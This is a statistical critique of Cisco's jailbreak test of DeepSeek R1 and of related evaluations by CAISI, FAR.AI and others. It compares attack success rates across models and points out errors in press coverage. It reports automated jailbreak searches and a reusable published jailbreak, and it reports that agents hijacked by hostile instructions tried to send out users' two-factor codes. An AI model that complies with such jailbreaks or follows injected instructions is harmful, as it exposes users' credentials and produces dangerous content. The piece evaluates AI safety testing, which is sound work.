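Random sampling makes this test better than many others, because the result also applies to the rest of HarmBench. Cisco's program succeeded on all 50 requests it tried. If it would have failed on 22 or more of the full 400, a random 50 would have included at least one of those about 95% of the time. Cisco therefore has good evidence that its program would succeed on at least 379 of the 400. Its statement that no prompt "from the HarmBench set" had failed to get an affirmative answer was slightly too broad, since it had tried only 50 of them.

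The result doesn't extend to the requests that criminals send, because a uniform sample gives every HarmBench request the same weight. SecurityWeek's *DeepSeek Compared to ChatGPT, Gemini in AI Jailbreak Test* lists HarmBench's seven categories, which include chemical weapons and copyright violations. Cisco says its 50 requests covered six of them, but it doesn't name the missing category, list the requests or give a random seed.

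### What 50 out of 50 supports

Cisco gives the other models' rates in a chart, and news sites made some mistakes in copying them. ITPro's *DeepSeek R1 has taken the world by storm* gives 26% for both o1-preview and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. But SecurityWeek reports that every model except R1 and o1-preview was between 36% and 96%, which leaves 36% for Claude. ITPro also reports that Claude failed on 87.5% of cybercrime requests and an average of about 26% in the other categories. Those figures fit 36% overall, since failures on 7 of 8 cybercrime requests and 11 of the other 42 would make 18 of 50.

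The counts below follow from the percentages.

| Model | Requests with a successful jailbreak | Rate | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 50 of 50 | 100% | 92.9% to 100% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (Meta) | 48 of 50 | 96% | 86.3% to 99.5% |
| GPT-4o (OpenAI) | 43 of 50 | 86% | 73.3% to 94.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro (Google) | 32 of 50 | 64% | 49.2% to 77.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 18 of 50 | 36% | 22.9% to 50.8% |
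| o1-preview (OpenAI) | 13 of 50 | 26% | 14.6% to 40.3% |

The gap between R1 and o1-preview is 74 percentage points, with a 95% interval of about 59 to 84, so chance can't explain it. R1 and Llama differ by two requests, and Fisher's test gives a p-value of about 0.50, which is no real evidence that R1 is weaker than Meta's model. For R1 and GPT-4o the p-value is 0.012, which is significant under Holm's correction for R1's five comparisons but just misses Bonferroni's stricter threshold of 0.01. The difference between Claude and o1-preview is not significant (p ≈ 0.39).

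These calculations treat the models' results as independent samples, although Cisco appears to have used the same 50 requests for every model. Cisco didn't publish the result for each request, but a paired test against R1 needs only the totals, because R1 failed on all 50. R1 and GPT-4o therefore differ only on the 7 requests that GPT-4o withstood, and McNemar's test gives a p-value of 2/2⁷, or about 0.016. For Llama, which withstood 2 requests, the p-value is 0.5.

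For Claude and o1-preview, the result of a paired test depends on how many requests succeeded against both models. The p-value would be about 0.06 if every request that succeeded against o1-preview also succeeded against Claude, and 0.47 if none did. So the difference between the two models would not be significant at the 5% level even with the full data.

Cisco wrote that R1's result "contrasts starkly" with those of other leading models. That is fair overall for o1-preview and Claude, but not for Llama. On cybercrime, it is doubtful even for Claude, which failed on 7 of 8 requests while R1 failed on all 8. Eight requests are far too few to rank the two models.

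### What counted as a failure

Cisco defines its attack success rate as the share of requests for which it found a jailbreak. This is a best-of-K rate, which counts a request as a success if any of K attempts works, and Cisco's post doesn't report K. Suppose R1 refused 90% of attempts, and the program made 50 independent attempts at each request. R1 would still comply at least once with each of the 50 requests in about 77% of such tests. So the 100% rate doesn't show that R1 complied every time, or even most of the time.

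Even if the $50 covered only R1, each successful jailbreak cost less than a dollar, however many attempts it took. For a company deciding whether to let customers use R1, this low cost may matter more than the number of attempts.

Cisco also omits the rate for unaltered requests, so readers can't tell how much the jailbreaking program added. Tech Monitor reported that Unit 42, the research team of the security vendor Palo Alto Networks, found R1 easier to jailbreak than other models, but that DeepSeek's system rejected direct requests for harmful content.

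The judge's rule is also unclear. Cisco says R1 gave an "affirmative answer" to every request, but an affirmative answer can still be useless. CAISI, the US government's testing centre, scored the amount of relevant detail as well as compliance when it examined a different Chinese model in 2026. NIST's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that jailbreaks often reduced the detail in that model's answers. Cisco's human checks probably caught the emptiest responses, but Cisco doesn't say how many responses people read or how often they overruled the software. A few false positives wouldn't affect the comparison with o1-preview, but two would be enough to put R1 level with Llama.

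### Which R1

The full R1 has 671 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). DeepSeek also released smaller models, from 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, made by distillation (training a small model to imitate a large one). Cisco describes both kinds but doesn't say which it tested, or whether it used DeepSeek's own service or another host. One reader asked about the size in the comments, and another asked for the procedure to reproduce the test, but the post includes neither.

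Settings that look minor can change a result considerably. Cisco's *Proprietary Problems*, a later test of 15 commercial models, found that attacks spread over several messages succeeded about 45 percentage points less often against xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast when its reasoning mode was on. The R1 post gives the temperature but no other model setting.

### The claim about cheap training

Cisco suggests that DeepSeek's cheap training methods "may have compromised its safety mechanisms". The methods it names are reinforcement learning (rewarding a model for good results), chain-of-thought self-evaluation (having the model check its own written reasoning) and distillation. As ITPro pointed out, no direct evidence links these methods to R1's poor result. The test compared six finished models from five companies, and the models differ in data, safety training, size and filters as well as in cost.

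The results don't fit the suggestion well. OpenAI's o1-preview is also a reasoning model, and it did best, while Llama 3.1 and GPT-4o, which are not, did almost as badly as R1. Distillation is a particularly poor explanation, because by Cisco's own account DeepSeek used it to make the smaller models from the large one. Distillation of that kind can't have weakened the full R1, and if Cisco tested a smaller version instead, the headline is about a model it didn't test.

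One commenter on the post suggested the simpler explanation that DeepSeek put little effort into teaching R1 to refuse, but the test can't confirm that either.

### What Cisco had to gain

The post's summary ends with a recommendation for "third-party guardrails", and the text twice mentions AI Defense, a Cisco product. Readers can therefore easily see Cisco's commercial interest, although Cisco never describes it as a conflict of interest. The post lists six researchers but does not identify which of them worked for Cisco or who paid for the university's part.

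Cisco's commercial interest is a reason to question whether all six rates are too high, and the obvious thing to ask is how many attempts the team made, which it did not publish. The gap between R1 and o1-preview is harder to attribute to bias, since Cisco could sell guardrails to users of either model. The gap could still be too large if the team spent more effort adapting its program to R1. R1 was also the model in the news, so a bad result for it would attract more readers than a bad result for Llama.

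The test doesn't support the recommendation. Cisco didn't run R1 with AI Defense or any other guardrail, so Cisco didn't measure how many of the 50 attacks a guardrail would have stopped.

### How the press changed the result

In Fortune's *Researchers say they had a '100% attack success rate' on jailbreak attempts*, Dyos (2025) wrote that the researchers had used "50 common 'jailbreak' prompts". The harmful requests came from HarmBench, but the jailbreaks came from Cisco's program. A reader would conclude that the researchers tried 50 well-known jailbreaks once each and that all of them worked. Gizmodo's *DeepSeek Gets an 'F' in Safety From Researchers* made a similar mistake, describing 50 "separate attacks" and a model that "failed to block a single attack attempt". R1 may have blocked hundreds of attempts before the program found one that worked on each request.

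Some coverage also made errors when comparing R1 with other models. TechRadar's *DeepSeek 'incredibly vulnerable' to attacks, research claims* attributed GPT-4o's 86% attack success rate to "GPT 1.5 Pro", a nonexistent model whose name seems to combine GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Techzine's *DeepSeek is unsafe and it's got nothing to do with China* contrasted R1 with the "robust" guardrails of chatbots from OpenAI and others and treated Llama as the only exception, a contrast that is hard to defend given GPT-4o's result.

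ITPro took the zero temperature to mean that each model followed its guardrails as strictly as possible. Temperature affects how random a model's output is, not how cautious it is. Cisco encouraged this mistake by calling zero "the most conservative setting".

Reporters could have described the result accurately in one sentence: "Cisco, which sells AI security software, found a way past R1's safeguards for all 50 harmful requests it tried, compared with 48 for Meta's Llama 3.1 and 13 for OpenAI's o1-preview." Few mentioned Llama near the top of their stories, perhaps because the comparison makes the result less dramatic.

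### The US government's evaluation

CAISI published a much larger evaluation in September 2025. It tested three DeepSeek models (R1, its update R1-0528, and V3.1) and four American ones (GPT-5, GPT-5-mini, gpt-oss and Claude Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks, most of which measured capability. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reports that, under a common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models.

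CAISI's 94% for R1-0528 is compatible with Cisco's result, whose interval goes down to 92.9%, though R1-0528 is a newer version of R1 and CAISI used different requests. CAISI's 8% for American models doesn't contradict Cisco's 26% for o1-preview either, because the models CAISI tested were newer.

CAISI also tested hijacking and found that agents built on R1-0528 were on average 12 times as likely to follow hostile instructions as those built on American frontier models. NIST's announcement doesn't give the two rates behind this ratio, which could be 12% against 1% or 60% against 5%. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers* (Ticong, 2025) gives both rates for one of the hijacking tests. Agents built on the original R1 tried to send out a user's two-factor login codes 37% of the time, against 4% for American models, a ratio of about nine.

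Ticong also writes that CAISI ran the models from locally stored weights (the files that contain a model's parameters). That can't be true of GPT-5 or Opus 4, because their developers don't release the weights. She gives jailbreak rates of 95% to 100% for DeepSeek and 5% to 12% for the American models. The first range excludes NIST's 94%, so she and NIST probably group the models or requests differently.

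NIST's announcement of the evaluation quotes the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, praising it as an evaluation of "American vs. adversary AI" and concluding that relying on foreign AI is "dangerous and shortsighted". Hartford, in *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, called the evaluation a political hit piece. He objected that CAISI had used private benchmarks that nobody could reproduce, had left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and had not clearly distinguished using DeepSeek's app from running a downloaded model privately. Hartford discloses that he makes "uncensored" AI models, so he has his own reasons to dislike a test that rewards refusals.

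His point about open models is partly right. CAISI did include one, OpenAI's gpt-oss, but Cisco's 96% for Llama shows that an American open model could be about as easy to jailbreak as R1. Comparing against more open models would have helped readers judge whether the weakness is typical of Chinese models or of freely downloadable ones. His objection to private benchmarks is also reasonable, though publishing them would have let developers train on them.

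None of this gives much reason to doubt the 94%. Cisco, which had a different interest and used a different method, also found R1 very easy to jailbreak. CAISI has since published results that would not help a campaign against Chinese AI. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*, from May 2026, reports that this newer model was cheaper to run than a comparable American one on 5 of 7 benchmarks. The GLM-5.2 assessment found that none of the public hijacking attacks CAISI tried worked on that Chinese model. Lutnick's conclusions about foreign AI in general deserve far more doubt than CAISI's measurements.

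### Why the published figures disagree

Other testers' results for R1 look inconsistent with a 100% failure rate. Arrieta (2025) found in *o3-mini vs DeepSeek-R1* that 12% of R1's responses were unsafe, compared with 1.2% for OpenAI's o3-mini. 0DIN, a bug-bounty programme started by Mozilla, rated R1's risk at 6.9. Promptfoo, which makes software for testing AI models, measured how often R1 refused to answer. For comparison, the table includes a test of DeepSeek's newer V4 Pro by Struppek and colleagues.

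| Test | Version | Test set and n | Attack and attempts | Judge or scoring | Result | Interest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cisco, January 2025 | R1, size not stated | 50 of HarmBench's 400 requests | Automated search, number of tries not stated | Software, with human checks | 100% (o1-preview 26%) | Sells AI security products |
| Arrieta, January 2025 | 70-billion-parameter R1 | Unsafe requests generated by ASTRAL, a testing tool | No search for jailbreaks mentioned | Semi-automated | 12% (o3-mini 1.2%) | Helped develop ASTRAL |
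| Promptfoo | R1 | 1,360 prompts on topics sensitive in China | Questions without a jailbreak | Counts refusals | A refusal rate, not an attack success rate | Makes testing software |
| 0DIN | 671-billion-parameter R1 | 16 evaluations | Randomly sampled jailbreaks | Risk rating | 6.9, "High Risk" | Collects reports of jailbreaks |
| CAISI, September 2025 | R1-0528 | Overtly malicious requests, n not in the announcement | A common jailbreaking technique | Judge not in the announcement | 94% (American models 8%) | Government promotes American AI |
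| Struppek and colleagues, May 2026 | V4 Pro | Weapons, cyberattack and terrorism requests, n not stated | Three attack strategies | Not stated | 98% to 100% | Their organisation specialises in stress-testing AI |

The most striking gap, 12% versus 100%, is between two tests that measured different things. Arrieta tested a smaller version of R1 and counted unsafe responses to the requests his tool had generated. Cisco counted a request as a failure if its program ever got the model to comply. A model can easily give unsafe answers to 12% of ordinary harmful requests and to nearly all of them when an attacker keeps trying.

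The subject of the requests can matter just as much. The Cloud Security Alliance's *DeepSeek R1 AI Model 11x More Likely to Generate Harmful Content* describes a test in which 78% of cybersecurity attacks got R1 to write insecure or malicious code, while only 6.68% of its responses contained toxic language. Quoting only one of these figures could make R1 look either dangerous or fairly harmless.

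Promptfoo's test has the largest stated sample but the least to do with jailbreaks. Its prompts cover topics such as Taiwanese independence, where a refusal is a sign of censorship rather than safety. The 1,360 prompts include about 20 on each topic, so if the correlation between answers on the same topic were 0.5, they would provide about as much information as 130 independent prompts. Promptfoo published its prompts, so anyone can repeat the test or dispute the choice of topics.

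The 0DIN rating, which also appears on the scorecard as "68.8% risk", isn't an attack success rate, so it isn't comparable to Cisco's 100%. Even if it did mean 11 successes in 16, the exact confidence interval would run from about 41% to 89%.

DeepSeek's paper on R1 passed peer review and was featured on the cover of *Nature*. *Why Did I Criticize That AI Paper* calls the DeepSeek paper's safety evaluation very thorough but objects that all the tests were static, meaning they didn't adapt as a real attacker would. The reviewed paper therefore couldn't establish how well R1 resists an attacker who keeps trying, which was the subject of Cisco's unreviewed post.

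### DeepSeek V4 Pro in 2026

All the R1 figures are now old. Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026), in *Security Stress Test*, tested V4 Pro for FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation. The model refused every harmful request they sent directly, but when they used any of three jailbreaking strategies, 98% to 100% of the requests succeeded in every domain.

The direct requests provide the baseline that Cisco's post lacks, and they show that the attacks accounted for nearly all of the model's compliance. One attack, a jailbreak published for an earlier DeepSeek model, succeeded on every request without any changes. This is more worrying than Cisco's 100%, because an attacker who can reuse the same text for any request doesn't need a program that searches for a new jailbreak each time. Struppek and colleagues estimate that the attack takes about 15 minutes of effort.

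They don't state the number of requests or how they judged the responses. The other two attacks each succeeded 99.6% of the time, which would fit one refusal in 250 responses, perhaps from 50 requests in each of five domains. If so, the sample was large enough to leave little statistical doubt about the result, but readers shouldn't have to infer its size from the success rate.

Struppek and colleagues report no results for rival models, so their test can't show whether V4 Pro is weaker than its competitors. CAISI's July 2026 assessment provides limited evidence, describing GLM-5.2 as potentially more robust to hijacking and jailbreaks than the other Chinese open models it tested, including DeepSeek V4. CAISI's cyber misuse test had only 30 requests and used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks for each model. If CAISI used the same 30 requests to choose the jailbreak and to score the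 model, the jailbreak success rates will be somewhat too high. CAISI avoided this problem in its hijacking tests by using a separate set of scenarios to choose the attacks.

CAISI ran the Chinese models on its own servers without extra filters and tested the American ones with the safeguards that customers get. It warns that DeepSeek's own service might give different results. The comparison is sensible for a company that plans to host the model itself, but not for one that plans to buy access from DeepSeek.

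The American models have changed as well. In *Proprietary Problems*, Cisco reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.4 failed on 2.74% of single-message attacks and 24.68% of attacks spread over several messages. The second figure is close to o1-preview's 26%, but the two tests used different attacks and requests, so the similarity doesn't show that OpenAI's models had hardly improved.
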